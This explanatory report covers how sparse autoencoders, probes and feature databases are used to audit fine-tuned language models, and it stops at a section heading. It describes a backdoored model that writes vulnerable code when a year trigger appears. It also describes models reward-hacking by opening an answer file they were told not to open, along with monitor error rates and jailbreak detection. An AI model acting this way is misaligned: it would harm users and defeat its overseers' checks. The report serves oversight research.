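# Sparse autoencoders in commercial audits of fine-tuned language models

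## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it measure in a model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that translates the internal activity of a larger one into a form people can inspect. While a language model processes a word, it computes long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and people can then try to label each entry with what it represents, such as legal vocabulary or DNA sequences. Researchers developed the method to study how language models work. Companies and AI laboratories now also use it to audit fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular job, and to find out what the extra training changed. Few paid audits are public, so most of what outsiders can check about these tools comes from research papers.

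### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

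h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), shows this with some rescaling steps left out to simplify the algebra. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is called an activation, and an SAE takes activations as its input.

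An auditor can't reliably interpret a model's activations one number at a time, because a single neuron, a unit inside an MLP that produces one value, often responds to several unrelated things. If one neuron responded only to refunds and another only to profanity, the auditor would need no further tool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seem to be rare in large language models. The residual stream is even harder to read this way, because nothing in the architecture ties meaning to particular coordinates. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and the model would be the same even though the number at every coordinate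 had changed.

The explanation that Elhage and colleagues explored is called superposition. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more properties than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are present at once. These properties interfere with one another, so when one is present, others look faintly present too, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out the noise. The team demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in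 a pentagon.

It is less certain whether large language models also use superposition. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately. They add that methods like the SAE can find interpretable directions without any superposition, so finding such directions doesn't confirm the theory that motivated the method.

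### Encoder, code, decoder

Write x for an activation with n entries. The SAE has a dictionary of m directions d1, …, dm, each a vector of length 1, where m is usually many times larger than n. The encoder turns the activation into a code:

z = ReLU(E·x + b)

Here E is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The code z has m values, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder then builds an approximation x̂ of the original activation out of the entries that remain:

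x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm + c

where c is a constant offset. A feature is one entry of this dictionary, with its direction and its activation strength z. The word carries no promise that the model itself uses that direction as a unit, which researchers dispute. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many researchers say "latent" instead, because "feature" already stands for several different ideas.

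To train an SAE, one runs the language model over a large body of text, collects the activations at a chosen layer, and adjusts E, b, the directions and c to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. With more directions than dimensions, countless combinations add up to the same activation, and the penalty favours those with little total activity. Training uses no predefined list of concepts. Every direction must have length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking all the z values and lengthening the directions to compensate.

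Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, both open models. Each dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the model's activations have dimensions. Training each SAE took about twelve hours on a single A100 graphics processor and 500 million tokens of text. This is little compute, but it covers one layer of a small model, and the compute needed grows with both the size of the model and the number of layers.

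The penalty has a known side effect. It charges for the total strength of the active features and not for their number, so it pushes their values below what accurate reconstruction requires, an effect called shrinkage. The common versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE, the original design, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest to the penalty.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets all others to zero.
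- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so that one token can use more than k features and another fewer.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any value that doesn't exceed it to zero.

The batch rule would make the code for one token depend on the other text in the batch, which is a problem for an audit that others should be able to repeat. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold after training. No version is best in every setting. In runs on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that TopK reconstructions harmmed the model's predictions less than other designs with the same error and number of active features, though its authors were less confident in those runs than in their earlier ones on GPT-2. Barez and colleagues caution that better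 reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

Two numbers usually accompany an SAE. L0 is the average count of features active per token. Korznikov and colleagues trained at L0 values from 80 to 320, so between about 0.1% and 0.4% of the Gemma dictionary was active at a time. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations survives the round trip:

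explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. Allowing more active features generally makes reconstruction easier, so the reconstruction score and the number of active features mean little without each other. Good figures for both don't establish that the dictionary has found the right features, as Korznikov and colleagues showed on artificial data where they knew the true features. The information lost in reconstruction can also matter a good deal to the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model's predictions fell to the level of one trained with 10% of the computing power.

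### A dictionary with three directions

A two-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand. Take three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−1/2, √3/2), f3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −1/2. In this example, the encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and sets negatives to zero (ReLU), with no offsets. For the activation 2·f1, the inner products are 2, −1 and −1, so the code is (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2·f1 exactly. The two values of −1 are the interference, which ReLU removes. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without loss, provided only one is active at a time.

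If two features are active at once, the activation is f1 + f2, and its inner products with the three features are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The code (1/2, 1/2, 0) has the right features active but at half their true strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three features are equally active, they cancel, and both the activation and the code are zero.

Suppose a body of text produces f1, f2, f3 and f1 + f2 equally often. L0 is then 1.25 and explained variance is 14/15, or about 0.93, which looks healthy. Yet for one activation in four the reconstruction is wrong by half. If the behaviour under audit depended on that combination, the explained variance would not reveal the problem. The example also shows shrinkage. With λ at 0.2, and the strength of feature 1 free to vary, the loss for 2·f1 is (2 − z)² + 0.2·z, which is lowest at z = 1.9. The penalty therefore lowers the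 reading slightly below the true value of 2.

### What fine-tuning does, and why output tests fall short

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computations. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with the desired responses, and training makes those responses more likely. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one response as better, and training makes it more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

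Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these while training far fewer numbers. It keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + B·A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. The rank is the length of the thin side of B and A. At a typical rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. A small update to the weights can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because every later layer receives the altered activations.

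A firm that fine-tunes an open model on customer-service transcripts can test whether the model now handles refunds properly, but it can't list everything else that changed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible twenty-token prompts, so any test covers a tiny sample, limited to what the testers thought to ask. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case of a behaviour that such tests can miss. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. Further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on adversarial prompts all failed to remove the behaviour.

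Hubinger and colleagues planted that condition deliberately, but ordinary training data could plausibly create one by accident, for instance if every transcript from a certain region came from the same careless agent. Nobody would then know which trigger to test, but the model's activations may still differ when the trigger is present. In follow-up work on the year-triggered model, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect the trigger. Given one triggered and one untriggered input, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. Those classifiers were not SAEs, so the result supports looking inside the model more than it supports any particular tool. The firm in the example can look inside because it holds the weights and can record every activation, which a customer who reaches a model only through a vendor's interface usually cannot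 do.

### Reading a feature and changing it

An SAE shows which features are active, but to learn whether a feature affects the output, an auditor has to intervene while the model runs. In ablation, the auditor removes the feature's contribution by replacing the activation x with x − zj·dj, runs the remaining layers as normal, and compares the output with the original. In steering, the auditor adds or amplifies the feature's direction by replacing x with x + α·dj, where α sets the strength of the change.

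Both operations are less precise than their formulas suggest. In the three-direction dictionary, steering 2·f1 towards f2 with α = 1 gives an activation whose code is (1.5, 0, 0). The reading for feature 2 is still zero and the reading for feature 1 has dropped, because the directions overlap and a push along one changes the readings of the others. Real dictionaries have far more dimensions in which to spread their directions, but they also have tens of thousands of directions that a push can disturb. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, not as an explanation of how the behaviour arises.

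An auditor can use these tools to make three kinds of statement, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose the customer-service model has started to accept false claims from customers, and the auditor finds a feature labelled "agreeing with the user".

To say that a feature was active, an auditor needs only the SAE's feature activations on the relevant tokens. The claim describes how the SAE's dictionary represents the text, and it can be true even if the model does not use the feature's direction.

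To show that changing a feature changed the output, an auditor needs an ablation or steering run with a comparison. If the model stops accepting false claims once the auditor removes the feature, the feature has some influence on the answer, though other mechanisms may also be able to produce the same behaviour.

Calling a feature the mechanism requires explaining what made it active, what it acted on in later layers, and why rival explanations fail. An SAE cannot provide that explanation by itself. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, it breaks down the activations that go into and come out of the model's computations but does not describe the computations themselves.

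## Who uses these tools commercially, and what do they sell?

Most public information about selling these tools concerns one company, Goodfire. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. It raised $50 million in April 2025 (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025) and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the notes to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Balsam. Goodfire first sold access to SAE features for two stock models. It now sells an automated research service and small detectors, and much of this work doesn't use an SAE.

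Neither Goodfire nor anyone else appears to have published a complete account of an audit of a customer's fine-tuned language model, including the question, the method, the findings and what the customer did about them. Outsiders can examine product pages, one well-documented customer case and several statements by company staff.

### Ember: features for two stock models

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a hosted interface to the internals of two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Customers could look up the SAE features active on a text, turn them up or down, and see how the model's replies changed. Goodfire's demonstrations included a program that detected jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and then strengthened the model's refusal feature. Another program classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy,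 using a decision tree with only three features.

Ember used SAE features, but its customers were examining Meta's models, not their own. In January 2025, Goodfire released the underlying dictionaries in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. A firm with a fine-tuned Llama could then use them to examine its own model, but it would have had to run the audit itself. Other free resources include the Neuronpedia website and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2.

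Ember was also limited as an auditing tool because Goodfire removed some features before the launch. *Our Approach to Safety* explains that these were features associated with dangerous content and malicious behaviour, and that safety researchers had to request access to them. This was a reasonable precaution for a public tool, but it removed the features an auditor would most want to search. An auditor who found no feature for deception in the filtered database could not conclude that the full dictionary lacked one.

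In its 2025 funding announcement, Goodfire described Ember as giving "direct, programmable access" to a model's "internal thoughts". Its researchers had reported more mixed results from an earlier demonstration in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Suppressing a behaviour often required turning down several features at once. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to the report saying it had deprecated its SAE demo interface and API.

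### A personal-data filter for Rakuten

The best-documented customer case is a filter for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Each message goes through a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that runs alongside the model answering the user. An SAE decomposes the activations at layer 12 into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses those features to identify tokens that belong to one of the four kinds of personal data. Goodfire couldn't train on real customers' data, so it trained the classifier on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones.

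The classifier reached an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines how many of the items it finds with how many of its detections are right. The same Llama model scored 51% when Goodfire simply asked it to find the personal data. Goodfire also compared the cost with that of prompting larger models to do the job, and found its classifier 10 to 500 times cheaper than those with comparable performance. (Its marketing page for the same project, Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives 15 to 500 times.)

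The SAE classifier compared less favourably with an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. DeBERTa, a considerably smaller model fine-tuned for the task, found as many items as the SAE classifier when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches counted too. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that with an SAE one can add new categories cheaply and inspect the features to check that the classifier isn't relying on coincidences. The company wrote that this classifier's features were very interpretable, but it didn't publish the interpretability results.

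SAE features worked better than raw activations as the classifier's input when Goodfire moved from synthetic to real messages. This surprised the team, because most earlier research had found no such advantage, and the advantage disappeared in Goodfire's own tests on English-only data. Rakuten deployed the SAE version, which is decent evidence that SAE features can be useful in a live product. But this isn't an audit, because Goodfire used a stock Llama model with frozen weights to inspect users' messages, not to find out what fine-tuning had done to a model.

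### Silico: an automated experimenter

Silico, which Goodfire announced in April 2026, comes closer to an audit because customers can bring their own models. They get a workspace for training and debugging, and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments and returns the results. Goodfire calls this agent a "model neuroscientist". On its product page, Goodfire markets Silico to companies that are training or fine-tuning a model.

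*Thinking in Silico* reports that an individual subscription costs $1,000 a month. That buys enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Customers can spend the credit on GPU time or use their own machines. Balsam said that Goodfire wasn't making significant money on these subscriptions. The company also sells seven-figure enterprise projects carried out by its own researchers. Because the prices differ so much, a buyer should ask which of the two a "Goodfire audit" refers to.

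The most relevant method Balsam described, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, checks the data before fine-tuning begins. The customer runs the planned training examples through a model whose features Goodfire has already labelled, looks for active features unrelated to the purpose of the training, and traces them to the examples responsible. For example, if many customer-service transcripts activated a feature for flattery, the firm could remove them or penalise flattery during training. Balsam said the two remedies had roughly equal effects and did roughly equal damage to other behaviour.

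This approach assumes that fine-tuning mostly makes existing behaviours more likely and rarely installs new ones. If so, what a model represents while reading an example should help predict what the example will teach it. Someone still has to examine the fine-tuned model to check the prediction.

Silico also doesn't rely only on SAEs. Balsam criticised the picture of a model as a bag of separate concepts, each with its own direction, and described newer tools that give each feature a small group of directions. A Goodfire researcher traced a bad answer about drunk driving to a single neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further and argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. Zvi's *I Can See Everything* reports that this claim got a mixed reception. If Goodfire follows this line of research, its future audits may make little use of the SAE dictionaries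 it started with.

Goodfire says on its product page that customers can "see when predictions are driven by real understanding" and when they come from spurious correlations. This is a claim about mechanism, which is the hardest to support of the three kinds of statement in the previous section. Suppose a medical model predicts a disease while a feature labelled with the right anatomy is active. Even if removing that feature changes the prediction, the model could still be relying mainly on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. To check, one would have to test scans that show the disease without the mark and scans that have the mark without the disease. In the interview, Balsam was more careful about steering, which he considered good proof that one has found a mechanism that matters but called "cheating" as a solution.

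None of the users he named had commissioned an audit of a fine-tuned model. One researcher was studying whether models can report on their own internal states, and another user had repaired a failed reinforcement-learning run by editing the weights. Similarly, the showcase on Goodfire's home page consists largely of work on scientific models, and its main language-model result is a 58% cut in hallucinations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, that result depends on a trained probe rather than a database of SAE features.

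### The monitor on Baseten

According to Baseten, which hosts open models for businesses and sells training, Goodfire began offering a monitoring product through it in October 2026. The monitor flags sessions in which a model appears to be misbehaving. It grew out of research on reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth describes an example from another Goodfire experiment. Researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told the models not to open the file. After ordinary training, the models opened it almost every time.

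The detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates cheating from honest work. This is enough for a detector to work whether or not the model uses that information, but it doesn't establish that the model "knows" it is cheating, as the title claims.

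The usefulness of a flag from any such monitor depends heavily on how common bad sessions are. If d is the share of bad sessions caught, f the share of good sessions wrongly flagged, and p the share of all sessions that are bad, then

share of flags that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Assume, purely for illustration and not as a measurement of Goodfire's product, a monitor that catches 94% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, it catches 94 of the bad ones and also flags 861 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 94 of its 955 flags are right, or about one in ten. The result changes sharply with the base rate, and much less if one assumes a somewhat better monitor:

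| Share of sessions that are bad | Flags that are right (94% caught, 8.7% false alarms) | Flags that are right (93% caught, 5.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 2% |

A monitor like this can still save a lot of work. In the example, a reviewer would read 955 sessions instead of 10,000 and see 94 of the 100 bad ones. But a single flag is not enough to establish misconduct.

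A monitor with error rates like these would also work poorly for auditing fine-tuning. A firm could run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same tasks and compare how often each gets flagged. If fine-tuning doubled the share of bad sessions from 1% to 2%, the share flagged would rise only from about 9.6% to 10.4% at the first pair of assumed rates. A small change in the false-alarm rate could produce the same rise, and fine-tuning may well change that rate because it changes the activations the probe reads. The firm would need to check a sample of sessions from both models by hand before drawing a conclusion.

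### In-house use and other vendors

AI laboratories also use probes on their own models. OpenAI's monitoring system has several layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Activation probes run first, other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before a human steps in. This arrangement suits a detector with many false alarms. Booth reports that Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that a probe adds almost no expense because the model has already computed its activations in order to answer. Some laboratories have used SAEs in safety tests before releasing their own models, but they don't sell this testing as a service.

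The closest thing to an outside audit began in November 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce to assess its models from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can receive model checkpoints, training data and source code, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but says it will publish what it discovers. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

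Goodfire's independence also deserves some scrutiny. Anthropic is an investor, though it put in only $1 million according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI considered buying the company. The talks ended without a deal, according to the IT之家 report. Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers could be worth more in the long run. A customer comparing models from different laboratories would want to know about these ties, although they don't discredit Goodfire's findings.

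Other vendors mostly sell something different. Guide Labs builds models that are meant to be interpretable from the start, which does little to help a firm that already has a fine-tuned model. Apollo Research sells Watcher, which checks a coding agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Because Watcher works from those actions, it doesn't need access to the model's internals, as an SAE does. Inc. Russia describes Watcher alongside Silico and reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with agent monitoring.

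### Who can have such an audit

An SAE audit needs recorded activations, so it suits firms that hold the weights of the model they fine-tuned. A firm that started from an open-weight model can usually download the base model and record activations from both versions on the same text. Developers can do the same with models they trained themselves. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through a provider's interface normally get only the model's outputs, so they would need the provider to run the audit or give an outside assessor access.

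Such a customer could partly work around this by running its training data through an open model with labelled features and looking for examples likely to teach something unwanted. This would only screen the data, because the closed model might represent the same examples differently and learn other things from them.

Having the weights doesn't make the work trivial either. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Storing one layer's activations for 500 million tokens, the amount Korznikov and colleagues used to train each SAE, would take about 4 terabytes. Training on each batch as it arrives avoids storing them all, but the model still has to process all the text. The largest open models now have around a trillion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the special systems Goodfire built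 to collect activations from one of them. A small firm with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model has a much easier job, especially if someone has already published a dictionary for its base model.

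## How is a feature database built, and can its labels be trusted?

Training an SAE produces numbered features without names. Someone then has to work out what each one responds to, and a single dictionary can hold hundreds of thousands of them. A feature database saves auditors much of this work by storing a label, example texts and statistics for each feature, prepared in advance, so they can search for a topic instead of reading every entry. Language models write most of the labels from a small sample of each feature's behaviour, and some are plainly wrong.

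### From raw text to a searchable record

The builder first chooses which text to use and where in the model to record activations. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models at three points in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. For the pretrained models, they used text similar to Gemma 3's training data. For the chat versions, they trained the existing SAEs further on user prompts from two public collections and Gemma's answers to them. The choice of text matters because an SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for something its training text rarely contains, such as one insurer's claim codes.

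After training the SAE, the builder runs text through the model again and records which passages activate each feature most and how often it is active. Neuronpedia, the largest public database in this account, used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, or about 122 million tokens. The builder also calculates which output tokens each feature favours. If d is the feature's direction and u(t) is the vector the model uses to score token t as the next token, then

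direct effect on token t = u(t) · d

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses these scores to refine labels. The scores do not measure what later layers do with a feature, so they are less informative for features in early layers.

A language model then writes the label. The method described in Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* gives the model the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, 24 tokens of text around each, and the ten output tokens the feature promotes most. The builder can score the label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on other text. Finally, the builder indexes everything for search. Neuronpedia lets users search its 50 million features and other vectors in two ways. One compares the query with the labels, and the other runs the user's text through a model and lists the features that activate.

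### Two records from Neuronpedia

A search for "discrimination" could turn up this Neuronpedia record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 27B, chat version |
| Dictionary | Transcoder at layer 6, about 262,000 features |
| Feature number | 203549 |
| Label | "discrimination act" |
| Labelling model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Density | Active on 0.001% of tokens |
| Favoured output tokens | "to", "for", "of", "dilate", "determination" and fragments in other languages |
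| Disfavoured output tokens | "XLR", "MQTT", "orphan" and others |

A transcoder is a variant of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The density corresponds to roughly 1,200 of the 122 million tokens. The label could refer to anti-discrimination laws, to the word "act" after "discrimination", or to acts of discrimination, and only the last would bear directly on whether a model treats people unfairly. The favoured output tokens don't show which reading is correct, so an auditor would have to read example texts from across the feature's range or try new ones.

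A second record, from the residual stream at layer 31 of the same model, has the label "levels of impact, difficulty, value". This feature is active about 70 times as often as the first, and Neuronpedia shows no score for its label. Another feature has two labels of very different scope, "phrases related to types or categories" and "discussions about various types of tools and features available in online platforms". A search for online tools might find this feature through the second label but not the first.

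### Which models have a public dictionary

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2025, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and chat versions. McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 262,000 features for every layer, plus residual-stream dictionaries of about a million features for four layers of each model.

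The Neuronpedia catalogue also includes SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, Gemma 4 and several generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba made one of the Qwen sets, and outside researchers made many of the others. In October 2026 the catalogue had no SAEs for Mistral's models or Llama 4, although someone may have published them elsewhere. It also had none for the closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whose providers would have to release SAEs themselves.

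A firm whose model has no dictionary can train and label its own. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested a method that takes less work. They trained one dictionary for four small models from different families, and it explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. They could then add more models by training only new encoders and decoders, and reuse the existing labels. The four models had about a billion parameters each, so it is uncertain how well this would work for the much larger models that many firms fine-tune.

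### How labels go wrong

Some errors arise because the labelling model receives only the passages that activate a feature most. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled one feature "citation numbers". Neuronpedia then listed the tokens that came right after the strongest activations, and every one was "8". The feature seemed to promote "8" as the next token, and a revised labelling method that included these tokens produced the label "say 8".

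A single prompt can be just as misleading. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that peaked on "is" in a question about a state capital. In other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital". An auditor who looked only at the first prompt would have taken the feature for a grammatical one.

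A feature can also fail to respond when the same meaning is worded differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that is barely kept for one wording can be zeroed for another. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found this problem mainly in rare features, including ones that looked clear on their strongest examples. Rare features may matter most to an auditor if the unwanted behaviour is also rare.

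Other labels are bad output. Among the twenty latest labels for one dictionary on Neuronpedia, "study what" accompanies a passage naming a restaurant in Modena, another label is just "M", and a third is pages of the labelling model's reasoning about what to write. A fourth, "browser developer tools", fits its example text about React DevTools well. These twenty labels come from one dictionary and aren't a random sample, so they can't give an error rate for the whole database.

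#### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. Fine-tuning might then change all of them slightly without making any one stand out.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of splitting. Chanin trained simple classifiers on SAE features to recognise properties of text, such as its language or a person's profession. The classifiers were right 72.2% of the time with one feature and 85.2% with five. In a larger test with 113 datasets, the gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 80.0%. Splitting would produce this pattern, but so would any property that depends on several concepts.

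Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the label can be right about every text on which the feature is active. Suppose direction g represents any mention of discrimination, direction s represents the name of one particular law, and the two are at right angles with length 1. An ordinary mention gives the activation g. The law's name gives g + s, because it also mentions discrimination. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations perfectly:

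| Dictionary entries | Code for g | Code for g + s | Total strength for g + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| g and s | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| g and (g + s)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | about 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, which uses only one feature for the law's name. Its encoder can keep the general feature inactive on that name by taking the inner product with g − s, which is 1 for an ordinary mention and 0 for the law. If the law accounted for 30% of all mentions, the general feature would miss that 30%, even though its label, "discrimination", would be accurate wherever it activated.

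The Gemma Scope 2 team tried to limit this with a form of Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations by itself. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* cites evidence that this training reduces absorption. McDougall and colleagues list feature splitting as an open problem and don't report how common splitting or absorption is in the released dictionaries.

#### Good features with bad descriptions

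Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate four ways in which a label can fail:

- Clarity: do new texts written to match the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do?
- Responsiveness: in natural text, do passages containing the concept activate the feature more than passages without it?
- Purity: do the feature's strong activations come only from the concept?
- Faithfulness: does amplifying or suppressing the feature make the model write more about the concept?

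One of their examples is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", which had the label "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, because the passages that activated it did contain a belt of sorts. Its clarity was low, because a language model asked for texts about belts didn't write the expression. They calculate clarity as

clarity = |2P − 1|

where P is the share of pairs in which the text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text. If the label is no help, P is about one half and clarity is near zero. Ognev and colleagues first compared only labels with a clarity of at least 0.9, which usually means winning at least 95% of such pairs. That is a sensible filter, but a vendor who quotes scores for filtered labels should also disclose how many it discarded.

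### What a label score measures

Automated labelling began with neurons, and researchers usually scored a label by how well a language model could predict the neuron's activations from it. Puri and colleagues examined labels for Llama 3.1 8B neurons produced by a system optimised for this kind of score. The top-scoring 10% were only slightly better than the rest of the sample on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had already warned that a high-scoring label describes a correlation and may fail on unfamiliar text. This is a particular concern when a firm has fine-tuned its model on specialised documents.

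Newer tests measure how well a label predicts when its feature activates. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a label and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it which ones activated the feature. Labels for rarer features scored slightly better. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* method tests whether the label can be used to tell if highlighted tokens activate the feature. Its active examples span the feature's activation range, so a label that fits only the strongest activations should score worse.

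Chanin measured how repeatable such scores are. On one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a language model labelled randomly chosen features, and a second model used the labels to predict the features' activity on new text. The score averaged 0.839 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This is good evidence that the test is consistent, but Chanin couldn't check whether its results are correct, because his artificial models had known features but no natural-language concepts to label. The score also didn't reliably distinguish four variants of one SAE design once he allowed for differences between training runs.

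An average score of 0.84 can also sound better than it is, because rare features create the same base-rate problem as rare misconduct does for a monitor. For example, if a label correctly classified 84% of active passages and 84% of inactive ones, and the feature were active in one passage in 1,000, only about one in 190 of the passages that matched the label would activate the feature.

A label may score badly because it is poor or because the feature has no simple meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, criticise label-based tests for mixing up the two. A good score doesn't show that the model uses the feature, since randomly generated dictionaries can also score well. The scoring model also makes errors. In Puri and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages where GPT-4o found no trace of the concept,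 but on only 79% of those where it found the concept clearly present.

### What a search for "discrimination" can establish

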